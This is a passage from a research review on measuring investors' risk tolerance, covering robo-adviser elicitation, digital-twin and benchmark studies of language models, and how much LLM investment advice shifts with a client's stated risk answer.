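3. It works out which level of risk aversion would make her chosen portfolio the best one, and averages this with her earlier choices in the same state.
4. Once it has asked often enough, it stops asking in that state and invests according to the average.

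The simulated investors had risk-aversion scores between 2.2 and 8.3, on a scale where each point equals two points of γ in Merton's rule. Any single choice could reflect a score up to three points too high or too low. With five questions per market state, the algorithm's results came close within two years to those of an adviser that knew the investor's risk aversion from the start. The algorithm also did better than investors who chose for themselves every month, even when choosing cost them nothing, because it averaged out their mistakes.

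Five choices give only a rough estimate of risk aversion, since their average still has a typical error of about 0.8 points on this scale. By one of the paper's worst-case formulas, about 25,000 choices are enough to guarantee the right score to the nearest 0.1 with 95% probability. The algorithm still does well because moderate errors cost the investor little. For someone whose best stock share is 60% under Merton's rule, with an expected excess return of 5%, holding 50% costs the equivalent of only 0.04% a year, while holding 30% costs about nine times as much.

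The result assumes that the investor's mistakes cancel out on average and that she and the adviser agree about what the market will do. Without that agreement, the adviser can't work back from her portfolio to her risk aversion. If her γ is 4.1 and she always expects an excess return of 8%, she will choose 60% in stocks every time. An adviser that assumes 5% will infer a γ of 2.6, however often it asks.

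The algorithm also assumes that her risk aversion within each market state never changes. After its five questions, it would not detect a change if she became more cautious with age or after an illness.

### How often to ask a client who changes

Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, assume instead that a client's risk aversion changes with her age, the state of the economy and personal events. The robo-adviser can account for her age and the economy on its own, but it learns about personal events only by consulting her.

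Consulting her constantly would be best if her answers were accurate. But the model assumes that recent market returns distort them:

reported γ = true γ × e^(−β × surprise)

The surprise is the average monthly amount by which the market has beaten expectations since the last consultation, and β is how strongly she reacts to it. Suppose β is 4 and the adviser consults her every month. If the market returns five percentage points less than expected one month, she reports a γ about 22% too high. If the adviser instead waits four months and the other three match expectations, the same bad month raises her answer by about 5%. Waiting lets good and bad months cancel out, but the adviser also takes longer to learn about personal events.

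Capponi and colleagues assume that the client has a 5% chance each month of a personal event that changes her risk aversion. A typical event raises it by about half or cuts it by more than half. With a β of 4 and market volatility of 20% a year, their approximate formula gives the following results.

| Time between consultations | Average gap between estimated and true risk tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
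| 2 months | 14% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 13% |
| 12 months | 18% |

Asking users about their risk tolerance works best at intervals of about four months, and asking every month is as bad as asking once a year. Some firms already discourage frequent changes to risk scores. Capponi and colleagues quote guidelines from Wealthfront, a large robo-adviser, which allows one change a month and encourages clients who attempt more than three a year to try another manager.

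The four-month figure depends on how much people really change, which the model probably overstates. The model implies about three large personal changes every five years, but the retests described earlier suggest that about four-fifths of what a measure reliably captures remains after five years. If the changes were a third as large on the model's logarithmic scale, the best interval would be about nine months.

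The model also leaves out ordinary random error, and its adviser relies only on the latest answer. Alsabah and colleagues' algorithm averages answers but never discards old ones. An assistant would need to combine several answers and give the recent ones somewhat more weight.

Capponi and colleagues treat a client's greater caution in a recession as a true preference and her greater caution after poor returns as a bias. This distinction requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption may well be right, but the client's answers can't confirm it, because she reports a higher γ in both cases.

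### Predictions from digital traces

Machine learning can use far more data than the share of a user's portfolio held in stocks. The fairest test of such a system is how well it predicts for people outside its training data, since a flexible model can fit the training data almost perfectly.

In *Machine learning for risk profiling*, Göncü, Kuzubaş and Saltoğlu ran this kind of test on 81,563 investors at a large Turkish pension company, using data from 2018 to 2022. They tried to predict how risky each investor's portfolio was and compared several methods with the score that regulations require. The best methods, which combine many small decision trees, improved on the official score only modestly, and every model left most of the variation in portfolio risk unexplained. Four variables worked about as well as the full questionnaire. The most useful predictors were age and the investor's own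 description of her attitude to risk, so asking the user remained one of the best sources of information even with machine learning.

Spending records seem to predict personality only weakly. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* analysed two million bank transactions by 2,193 people and predicted their Big Five personality traits with an average correlation of 0.15, or 0.21 after correction for measurement error. At 0.15, an assistant that sorted users into thirds on a trait such as extraversion would put about 37% of them in the right third, compared with 33% by chance. Risk tolerance isn't one of the Big Five, so it could be easier or harder to predict, but the result is a reason not to assume that a long list of purchases gives a detailed picture of the buyer.

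Predicting specific choices may be more promising. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) tested representation learning, which condenses information about a person into a short list of numbers. Models using these numbers predicted choices in behavioural experiments better than machine-learning models without them, and about as well as an established psychological model. But the numbers don't necessarily correspond to risk tolerance, since they could equally reflect how someone reads the instructions.

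Accurate predictions about new people also can't show that a system has learned about risk tolerance. A model trained on the American pension records could use a new employee's hiring date to predict fairly well how much of her pension was in stocks, because that date determined her default. The prediction would add no information about how much risk she was willing to take.

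## Can a language model read risk tolerance from conversation and memory?

A user's brokerage account may show that she sold her shares during a crash, but not why. In conversation she can explain that she panicked, or that she needed the money for a new roof. An assistant can also follow up when her answer is vague, which a fixed questionnaire can't do. To build a risk profile this way, the assistant has to record what she says correctly, estimate her attitude to risks she hasn't discussed, and notice when her attitude changes. Researchers have mostly tested these skills separately.

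### Recording what the user says

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model interviews investors. They recruited 64 people at a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant read a short investor profile and played that investor in an interview with an adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The interview ended when the model rated its information as sufficient, typically after about five minutes. The researchers then counted how many of the investor's three key preferences the model had recorded correctly. For comparison, a human financial expert interviewed three participants for each profile.

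| Investor profile | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, interested in healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, seeking regular income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking, seeking undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taking investor. The expert's scores come from only nine preferences per profile, so 89% means eight out of nine. Someone no better than the model would get at least eight right about 3% of the time, so the gap for the risk-taking investor is probably real, but the gap for the conservative investor could easily be due to chance.

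Takayanagi and colleagues scored preferences about types of share, such as the company's industry or how consistently it pays dividends. They didn't score how large a loss the investor would accept, so their results don't show that language models fail to recognise people who like risk. The risk-taking investor wanted undervalued companies in cyclical industries, whose profits rise and fall with the economy. Some participants confused these terms, and others contradicted themselves, for example by asking for non-cyclical shares in a cyclical industry. When participants were unsure or inconsistent, the model sometimes recorded preferences they had never expressed.

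Users can be just as inconsistent about risk. If someone says she is comfortable with risk but couldn't bear to lose any of her savings, an assistant should point out the conflict and ask what she means, because a profile based on only half of her statement would be misleading.

In the second part of the experiment, each participant discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them as investments. The average correlation between this ranking and an expert's ranking for the same investor was 0.11 when the adviser had no profile and 0.31 when it used the profile it had recorded. With a profile, the correlation was 0.48 if the adviser had captured more than half of the participant's preferences and −0.23 if it hadn't. A wrong profile may therefore be worse than none, although these averages imply that only about seven participants had one.

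Participants gave the advisers with and without a profile almost the same score for understanding their needs, about 5.7 out of 7. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to reuse a cheerful, extroverted adviser than a cautious, conscientious one. Yet their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to the extroverted adviser (0.12, compared with 0.26), which tended to pass over serious drawbacks. With 31 participants, the difference in rankings could be due to chance. Even so, an assistant can't treat a user's satisfaction as evidence that it has understood her attitude to risk.

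The participants also played investors whose preferences were written before the conversation began, so the experiment tested whether the model could extract and record those preferences. A real user may never have decided how much she is prepared to lose. An assistant that records her answer perfectly also records the error in it, which is large for a single rating of financial risk. A newer model should invent fewer preferences than Llama-3.1 8B did, but it can't remove the user's own error.

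### Predicting answers the user hasn't given

An assistant may have a lot of information about a user without having asked how she feels about a particular risk. Researchers study this situation with digital twins, language models given detailed information about a real person and prompted to answer new questions as that person would.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans in *Twin-2K-500*. Each participant spent almost two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave most of these answers to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to predict the rest, which came from 17 tasks, mainly classic experiments on judgment and choice. The participants repeated those tasks two to four weeks later, so the researchers could compare the twins' accuracy with how consistently the participants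 answered.

| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59% |
| Digital twin | 72% |
| The same person, two to four weeks later | 82% |

For questions with a numerical scale, accuracy depends on how close two answers are, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins were 88% as accurate as people's own retests. Random guessing is 72% as accurate as the retests, so the twins covered about 56% of the gap between guessing and the retests.

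A model can also beat random guessing just by using general patterns in how people answer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of these patterns from the effect of information about the individual. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies, on topics including politics, privacy and creativity, and compared their answers with predictions based on different amounts of information.

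| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 63% | 0.00 |
| The model, with no information about the person | 73% | 0.08 |
| The model, with 14 demographic facts | 75% | 0.15 |
| The model, with answers to over 500 questions | 75% | 0.20 |

The correlations measure how well the model could tell people apart. Even a correlation of 0.20 would barely help an assistant sort its users into cautious, medium and bold thirds. Hundreds of answers about personality, ability and preferences added little to what the model could infer from facts like age, income and political party.

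Twins built from real conversation have produced a more encouraging figure. Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. The twins predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers when retested. Park and colleagues also reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but they calculated them across the questions each person answered, not across people.

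That kind of correlation can be high even if the model has no information about the individual. In the Dutch survey described earlier, people rated their willingness to take risks about a point higher for finances than for health. A model that gave every user the two average ratings would correctly predict that most people are bolder with money, but it could not distinguish bold users from cautious ones.

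Newer models have not improved much on the original twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the 17 tasks with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The models also underestimated high answers and overestimated low ones. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an uncertain prediction should lie closer to the average, as in Kelley's formula. But a user with an unusual attitude to risk would probably get a profile closer to the average than she really is.

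Zhang and Ma also had the models predict answers to a personality questionnaire from different sets of information. The models predicted nearly as well from the psychological scales most closely related to the traits in question as from everything in the dataset. If the same holds for risk tolerance, a few questions about risk would be more useful to an assistant than months of conversation about other subjects.

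### How the twins handled risk

Only a few of the tasks involved risk, and the twins did badly on the two that most resemble a user's own decisions. In one, participants chose between a safer lottery with a smaller reward and a riskier one with a larger reward. People were divided, but all of Toubia and colleagues' twins chose the safer lottery, even though the researchers had given each twin its participant's answers to several other lottery questions. An assistant that predicts the same choice for every user can't distinguish users by their risk tolerance.

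The other task described a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who catch it and a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did, so at most 59% of the twins can have made the same decision as their human counterparts. An assistant that assumed everyone would accept the vaccine would be right 55% of the time. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the five models with reported rates refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

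People may refuse the vaccine for reasons other than a low tolerance for risk. Some think it is worse to cause a death than to allow one by doing nothing, and others distrust doctors. Toubia and colleagues suspect that the twins' answers reflect more trust in medicine than people have, because the twins also rated a surgeon's decision more favourably. Whatever the reason, an assistant that relied on such a twin would predict that almost every user would accept a medical risk that nearly half would refuse.

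Neither study used the twins to predict a person's risk-aversion coefficient, γ. The questions that measured it were included in the twins' input. These results therefore concern particular risky choices, and the twins could be more or less accurate on a standard measure of risk tolerance.

### Guessing lottery choices from demographics

An assistant that has just met a user may know little beyond her age, her job and where she lives. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well two older models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, could predict lottery choices from such facts. For each of 1,307 survey respondents in four cities, they gave the model the person's city, age, gender, education and income, and asked it to choose between lotteries as that person would. They then estimated γ from the real and the simulated choices.

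| City | People | γ from real choices | γ from GPT-4o | γ from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o's estimates of risk aversion were two to three times too high in every city. The estimates from o1-mini were closer, except in Dhaka, where the two models were about equally wrong. In Hong Kong, o1-mini underestimated risk aversion. If the Sydney figures applied to the earlier gamble between living on 50 and 150 thousand a year, the average participant would value the gamble at about 94 thousand. GPT-4o's estimate would put that value at 82 thousand, which wrongly implies that the participant would take a guaranteed 85 thousand over the gamble.

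GPT-4o did put the four cities in the right order, from most to least cautious. This may not reflect any knowledge of their residents, because the lotteries also differed from city to city. For example, participants in Nanjing used Holt and Laury's list, while those in Sydney and Hong Kong chose between a gamble and a fixed sum.

Song and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's estimate of γ for the Nanjing participants rose from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the true value of 0.13, when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. If current models have the same weakness, a bilingual user's risk profile could depend on which language she uses.

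These are comparisons between groups. The researchers modelled γ as a function of age, gender, education and income, so two people who matched on all four had the same estimated γ, however differently they chose. A better model wouldn't remove this limitation. In the German survey described earlier, a long list of personal characteristics explained 17% of the variation in people's willingness to take risks. The best prediction from those characteristics would have a correlation of about 0.41 with people's answers, which is lower than the correlation between the same person's answers to the same question six months apart.

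### Noticing that a preference has changed

People often mention a life event without explaining how it has changed what they want. A user might tell her assistant that her mother has moved in with her, but never add that she now wants safer investments.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this kind of inference. They generated six months of conversation, averaging about 4,300 turns, for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally, a life event changed several of a user's preferences. The user mentioned the event without stating her new preferences, though she sometimes expressed them later. For instance, one user enjoyed open-ended philosophical discussion until she became a chief executive, after which she preferred direct advice. The model had to choose which of five replies best suited the user. If a preference had changed, one of the replies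 matched the old preference.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models tested, answering 52.8% of questions correctly. The average was 26%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores could fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the history, so the most plausible-looking reply was usually wrong.

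All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. The difference was modest, at 29% of wrong answers instead of 25%. The models answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences correctly and 27.9% of questions about unchanged ones, so failing to update explains only a small part of their poor performance. When the user had expressed the outdated preference within the previous two weeks, it accounted for 48% of wrong answers.

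A smaller experiment with two newer models isolates the problem better. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what each model could read before answering.

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months of conversation | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27% | 58% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49% | 69% |
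| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the right passage was not the models' main difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that conveyed the change without naming the new preference worked almost as well, which suggests that the models weren't just matching words.

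Even when the change was stated, the models answered many questions incorrectly. Some of the replies may have been ambiguous, because the same two models could identify the preference behind a single reply only about 82% of the time. People could usually infer the changes. Three people read the conversation about the life event for each of 60 questions, and the majority picked the intended new preference 87% of the time. Their task was easier than the models' because the researchers told them the old preference and which aspect of it to consider.

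The results for notes are especially relevant to stored profiles. Li and colleagues told the models to write down any preference that changed and why, yet the models did worse with their notes than with the original conversations. A note-taker has to decide what matters before knowing what the question will be. If an assistant shortens "my mother has moved in and I'm paying for her care" to "lives with mother", it loses the cost of care, which is the detail that would matter most for the user's investments.

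Searching the old conversations worked poorly too. Common search methods select the passages most similar to the question, but a remark about a mother moving in has little in common with a question about share funds. One keyword method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the passages these methods selected, its accuracy on changed preferences fell by about 9 to 12 points.

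### Do life events change people that much?

Li and colleagues based the frequency of changes in their simulation on a study of 160 people. Over 13 weeks, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale in seven surveys. They also described an event they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated these before and after the event. Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% were followed by a shift of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings.

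Some of those shifts must be measurement error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points and a reliability of 0.6, about one in ten would move by three points or more through error alone. If the errors are also independent, at least two of the six ratings would move that far after about 11% of events. The share of events that changed people's preferences could therefore be well below 17.5%. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

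Four of the 52 preferences concerned risk and novelty. Li and colleagues calculated the 17.5% from all kinds of preference and don't give a separate figure for risk. The benchmark has no separate score for risk either. About three-quarters of its simulated conversations are meant to involve emotional support, storytelling or romance, and many of the preferences concern how the user wants the assistant to talk. The 52.8% therefore doesn't show how often a model would recognise a change in risk tolerance.

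A benchmark for risk tolerance would also need different correct answers from HorizonBench, where an event that changes a preference always replaces it with something clearly different. In Sahm's data, risk tolerance fell only modestly, if at all, after a job loss or a serious diagnosis. Losing a job usually changes risk capacity much more sharply. When a user loses her job, an assistant should immediately reconsider how much she can afford to lose, but it has little reason to change its estimate of how much risk she is willing to take. A model that had learned to expect a new preference after every major event might wrongly change that estimate too.

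### Storing risk tolerance as a dated record

An assistant's memory can at least make changes in risk tolerance easier to track. *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that has been part of a commercial investment assistant since July 2026. For each user, the system stores lasting attributes, including risk tolerance, goals and time horizon. When an attribute changes, it saves the earlier version with the dates it applied. If a user described herself as bold until May and cautious afterwards, the assistant can therefore tell which description is current.

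TrackMem also avoids one of the search problems in HorizonBench, because it retrieves all of a user's attributes for every question, whatever the wording. If a user asks about a share fund, the assistant receives her recorded risk tolerance even if she last discussed it months ago in different terms. This only helps if the system has kept the record up to date. A language model has to identify when something she says affects her risk tolerance, and any mistake stays in the record until a later conversation corrects it.

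Cheung and colleagues tested TrackMem on 15 computer-generated conversations between investors, each covering between six and twenty months. One set of 301 questions targeted common memory failures. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answering, TrackMem averaged 73.9% across the four question types, compared with 69.4% for the best competing system. Its largest advantage was on figures that an investor had revised, such as a price target, where it scored 86.5% against 73.4%. It scored only 61.5% on questions about how and why an investor's opinion had changed.

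Those results probably overstate TrackMem's advantage somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings using the same questions and ran its competitors with default settings. The advantage also depended on the model that answered. With a model that reasons before answering, TrackMem was barely ahead of the best competitor, and giving that model the entire conversation worked slightly better than either. None of the reported scores is for risk tolerance alone. Risk tolerance is probably more like an opinion than a price target, because people rarely state a new value for it.

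When real people used the system, it recorded figures from the assistant's replies as the user's own commitments. The test conversations had not exposed this problem. For example, if the assistant had suggested that a user keep 60% of her savings in shares, the system could later treat the 60% as her decision. Cheung and colleagues changed the system so that it adds a figure to the user's record only if she states or adopts it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a user may adopt a figure simply because the assistant proposed it.

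The system also had trouble updating investment rules that applied to a user's whole portfolio. It had stored a separate copy of each rule under each company she discussed, so when she changed a rule, some copies stayed the same. A user who decided to stop borrowing to invest could still have received advice based on the old rule when she asked about a particular company.

The stored description of a user can change even when the user hasn't. After each relevant conversation, a language model rewrites the description of the attribute by combining the old text with the new information. Cheung and colleagues tested this step with a small amount of randomness and found that processing identical conversations again moved the accuracy of answers about one investor from 71% to 60%. They now run the step with the randomness turned off, but the result is still a reason for an assistant to keep the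 user's exact words alongside any summary, because the summary alone doesn't show whether the user's attitude has changed or only the wording.

An assistant with a good memory may also use it too often. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a benchmark based on anonymised social media activity. Adding a memory system made some models more likely to bring up personal information where it didn't belong, and others less likely. The paper also separates short-term interests, such as those related to a trip, from lasting preferences. A similar distinction would help with risk. A user who becomes nervous about flying the week before a holiday hasn't necessarily become cautious in general, and the assistant needn't mention her nervousness when she asks how a pension works.

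### What remains to be tested with real users

The evidence that a language model can read risk tolerance is strongest when the user states it plainly. A model can usually record a clear statement, and it can use a change much more reliably if the user says what has changed. The evidence is much weaker when the user only implies their tolerance. Digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers, including some about lotteries, still failed to predict who would take a risk. An assistant should therefore respond to a casual remark, or an event such as a parent moving in, by asking a question rather than updating the profile.

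All of this evidence is indirect. The participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study played invented investors, the twins learned from survey answers, and HorizonBench and TrackMem's test questions used simulated people. None of these studies estimated real users' risk tolerance from several months of their conversations with an assistant and compared the estimate with a separate measurement.

A fairly simple test would have volunteers who already use an assistant rate their willingness to take financial risks, then rate it again six months later. The assistant would estimate the first rating from their earlier conversations without seeing it. In the Basel and Berlin study, ratings made six months apart had a correlation of 0.57. If the assistant's estimates predicted the later ratings less well than that, the assistant would do better to ask the question, which takes a few seconds. The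 estimates could still be useful if combining them with the user's own answer predicted the later rating better than the answer alone.

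## What happens to investment advice built on a stated risk tolerance?

An assistant has to turn a user's stated risk tolerance into a recommendation, such as how much of her savings to hold in shares. Several recent studies have examined this step by changing the client information given to a language model and recording how the recommended portfolio changes. In most of them, stated risk tolerance has a large effect on the portfolio, so much of the error in a client's answer ends up in the advice.

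### How much weight models give the answer

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a menu of 20 investment products. They varied the clients' characteristics almost independently to separate the effect of each. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

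For most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight. Aggressive clients got shares, conservative clients got bonds, and income hardly mattered. Age and time horizon came a distant second, except with GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, which spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo summarise this with a concentration score:

concentration = sum of (each characteristic's share of the weight)²

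A score of 1 means that a single characteristic determines the whole decision. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for the amount it put into shares, about what it would score if one characteristic had 88% of the weight. Web search made GPT-4o's decisions about cash much less concentrated and its decisions about shares slightly more concentrated. With the three newer models, web search also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

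Ross and Lo argue that no sensible rule should depend on a single input, because suitable advice also reflects a client's age, income, time horizon and need for cash, though they don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. That is a fair criticism of a model that ignores income. But weighting risk tolerance heavily isn't a mistake in itself, since the only fact about the client in Merton's rule is her risk aversion, γ. However, a language model has only the client's stated risk tolerance, which measures γ with a lot of error.

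The invented clients may also exaggerate the effect somewhat because they were spread across the whole range of risk tolerance. Many real people cluster in the middle or at the cautious end, which leaves less variation for the answer to explain.

*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found more favourable results. The models generally gave suitable advice that reflected important characteristics of the investor, and larger models responded to those characteristics more than smaller ones. The recommended portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. This is weak evidence of skill, because the models may have learned from their training data which investments had done well.

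### Human advisers tailor less

Bakshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Rumpf and colleagues (2026) in which a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to a client's declared risk tolerance as advice from human professionals or lay people did.

Human advisers aren't necessarily right to respond less to a client's stated risk tolerance. Foerster and colleagues (2017) studied Canadian households and found that advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Differences among advisers explained more of the variation in portfolio risk than clients' own characteristics did, including their stated risk tolerance. Giving everyone much the same portfolio keeps errors in clients' answers from affecting the advice, but it also fails clients who really can't bear losses.

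Professional advisers showed signs of projecting their own investment preferences onto clients, particularly when they recommended riskier portfolios, according to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). In the study, Baeckström and Matkovskyy asked 190 advisers and nine language models to choose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients.

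Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences in the clients' circumstances. This is compatible with Rumpf and colleagues' findings, because a model can respond strongly to one stated answer and weakly to everything else, which is the pattern Ross and Lo found. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them.

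Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimated that £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years under the most cautious model and £230,700 under the average adviser. The difference is about one percentage point a year, which a typical adviser's fee of 1% would cancel almost exactly. Clients under the most cautious model would have given up returns for little reduction in long-term volatility.

Human advisers also disagree about a client's risk profile. The University of Zurich describes a study by Hens and Nordlie (2025) in which bankers from one Swiss bank rated how much risk suited each of ten clients, on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard rated the same clients 16 times each. The bankers' ratings of a given client varied more than the chatbots', although the chatbots relied on general rules and missed client-specific details. A client who changes banker may therefore get a different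 risk profile even if her answers stay the same.

### When the user doesn't mention risk

Many users don't mention their risk tolerance when they ask a model for investment advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a language model for financial advice. Only 40% used words that referred to their risk preferences when asking how to invest. For the rest, the model has to ask, guess from other details, or use a default.

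Models seem to have different default risk tolerances. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, three models from 2024 each answered an investor questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab 100 times, told only to answer as an individual investor. GPT-4o averaged 25 points for risk tolerance and came out as a moderately aggressive investor. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 averaged about 20 and came out as moderate. GPT-4o's answers also varied the most between attempts.

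A stated attitude to risk overrode these defaults. The average score was around 10 when the prompt described the investor as risk-averse and between 34 and 39 when it described her as risk-seeking. The choice of model therefore matters most for a user who doesn't state an attitude to risk. However, the models were playing an investor, and they may recommend something different to a client.

*One Advisor for the Whole World?* compares the advice leading models gave on the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, posed in each country's own language. The recommendations varied between models but hardly varied between countries, even though the explanations referred to local conditions. The models also did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it.

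### One client, two answers

Bakshi and colleagues measured how much the advice changes when the same person answers the risk question twice. They used 800 households from the 2007 and 2009 Survey of Consumer Finances retest, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. They gave seven current models two profiles of each household, identical except for the risk answer. Both profiles listed age, education, income, wealth and financial assets as of 2007. For each profile, the models recommended a percentage to hold in shares.

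The table shows the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
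| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Most people gave the same answer both times and their advice barely changed, so the average over all households understates the change for everyone else. Depending on the model, the recommendation changed by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of households. Little of this comes from randomness in the models, since asking the same question twice changed the advice by a few points at most.

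Some of these people had probably changed their minds during the financial crisis, in which case the advice should have changed too. But Bakshi and colleagues repeated the test with the Basel and Berlin participants' two ratings, made six months apart with no crisis in between, and the advice still changed by 11 to 18 points on average. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even when it included an instruction to act in the client's best interest.

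To see directly how the models used the stated risk tolerance, the researchers described 100 more recent households eleven times each, once for every answer from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended allocation to shares by between 5.3 and 7.8 percentage points. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any household, whatever their age or wealth.

If a user with £50,000 to invest rates her willingness to take risk at 7 in January and 5 in July, then on these figures the models would recommend putting £5,300 to £7,800 less in shares in July. Shifts of this size are common within six months, so a change like this would be ordinary for a returning user.

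Real households' portfolios differ far less. With other facts held constant, one point on the scale goes with a difference of only 0.9 percentage points in the share of stocks people hold. This small difference isn't a good guide to how much advice should change, because many people never adjust the portfolio they were given.

### Younger clients get less stable advice

The advice changed by an average of 20.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. This is partly because younger people changed their answers more often (53% did, compared with 34% of the oldest group). A one-point change in an answer on the 0–10 scale also moved the models' advice more for clients under 40 (8.4 percentage points) than for those aged 60 and over (5.2).

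This follows from how the models treat age. They recommended an average of 85% in shares to the boldest young clients but only 55% to the boldest older ones, so a young client's answer can move her allocation across a wider range. That can be reasonable, because someone with decades until retirement can bear the risk of holding more shares if she wants to. But it also makes an error in her answer more expensive, and she has more years to live with the consequences.

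Poorer households also got less stable advice. It changed by an average of 17.1 points in the bottom third by wealth and 11.2 points in the top third. Most of that gap disappeared once Bakshi and colleagues controlled for age, income and education, since the poorer households tended to be younger.

### How much should the advice move?

Advice should take a client's stated risk tolerance into account, because the answer contains some information. Kelley's formula gives the answer in these profiles a weight of about a third, so the advice should move about a third as far as it would if the answer were perfectly accurate.

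Applying this standard requires knowing how far each model would move if the answer were perfectly accurate. Bakshi and colleagues tried to find out by adding a note to the prompt saying that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the models responded almost exactly as they had without the note, so they had apparently been treating the answer as highly reliable all along. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 showed 89% of its response with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed 77%. The degree of overreaction is then roughly:

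overreaction ≈ share of the full response shown without the note / weight the answer deserves

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this gives 0.77 / 0.33, or about 2.3. The more exact calculation gives 2.4. Mistral Large 4 has the highest figure, 3.3.

These ratios hold only if the error in an answer is unrelated to the client's true tolerance and to the facts in her profile, and if the advice changes linearly with the answer. They also depend on two more doubtful assumptions, that the two-year retest measures the reliability of the answer and that the note showed how a model would treat a perfect answer. A model might have ignored the note and still discounted the answer, which would make the ratios too high. Or the note might have led it to rely on the answer more than it otherwise would, which would make them too low.

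The assumption about reliability is easier to check, because one can repeat the calculation with other values.

| Assumed reliability of the answer | How many times too far the advice moves |
|---|---|
| 0.47 (two-year retest) | 2.4–3.3 |
| 0.57 (six-month retest) | 1.8–2.4 |
| 0.68 | 1.4–1.8 |
| 0.80 | 1.1–1.5 |

The six-month figure is probably the fairest, since people's risk tolerance has had less time to change. By that figure, the models move the advice about twice as far as they should. Bakshi and colleagues know of no single risk question with a reliability of 0.80. An assistant could reach that level by averaging about five good questions, and the amount Claude Sonnet 5.5 currently moves the advice would then be close to justified.

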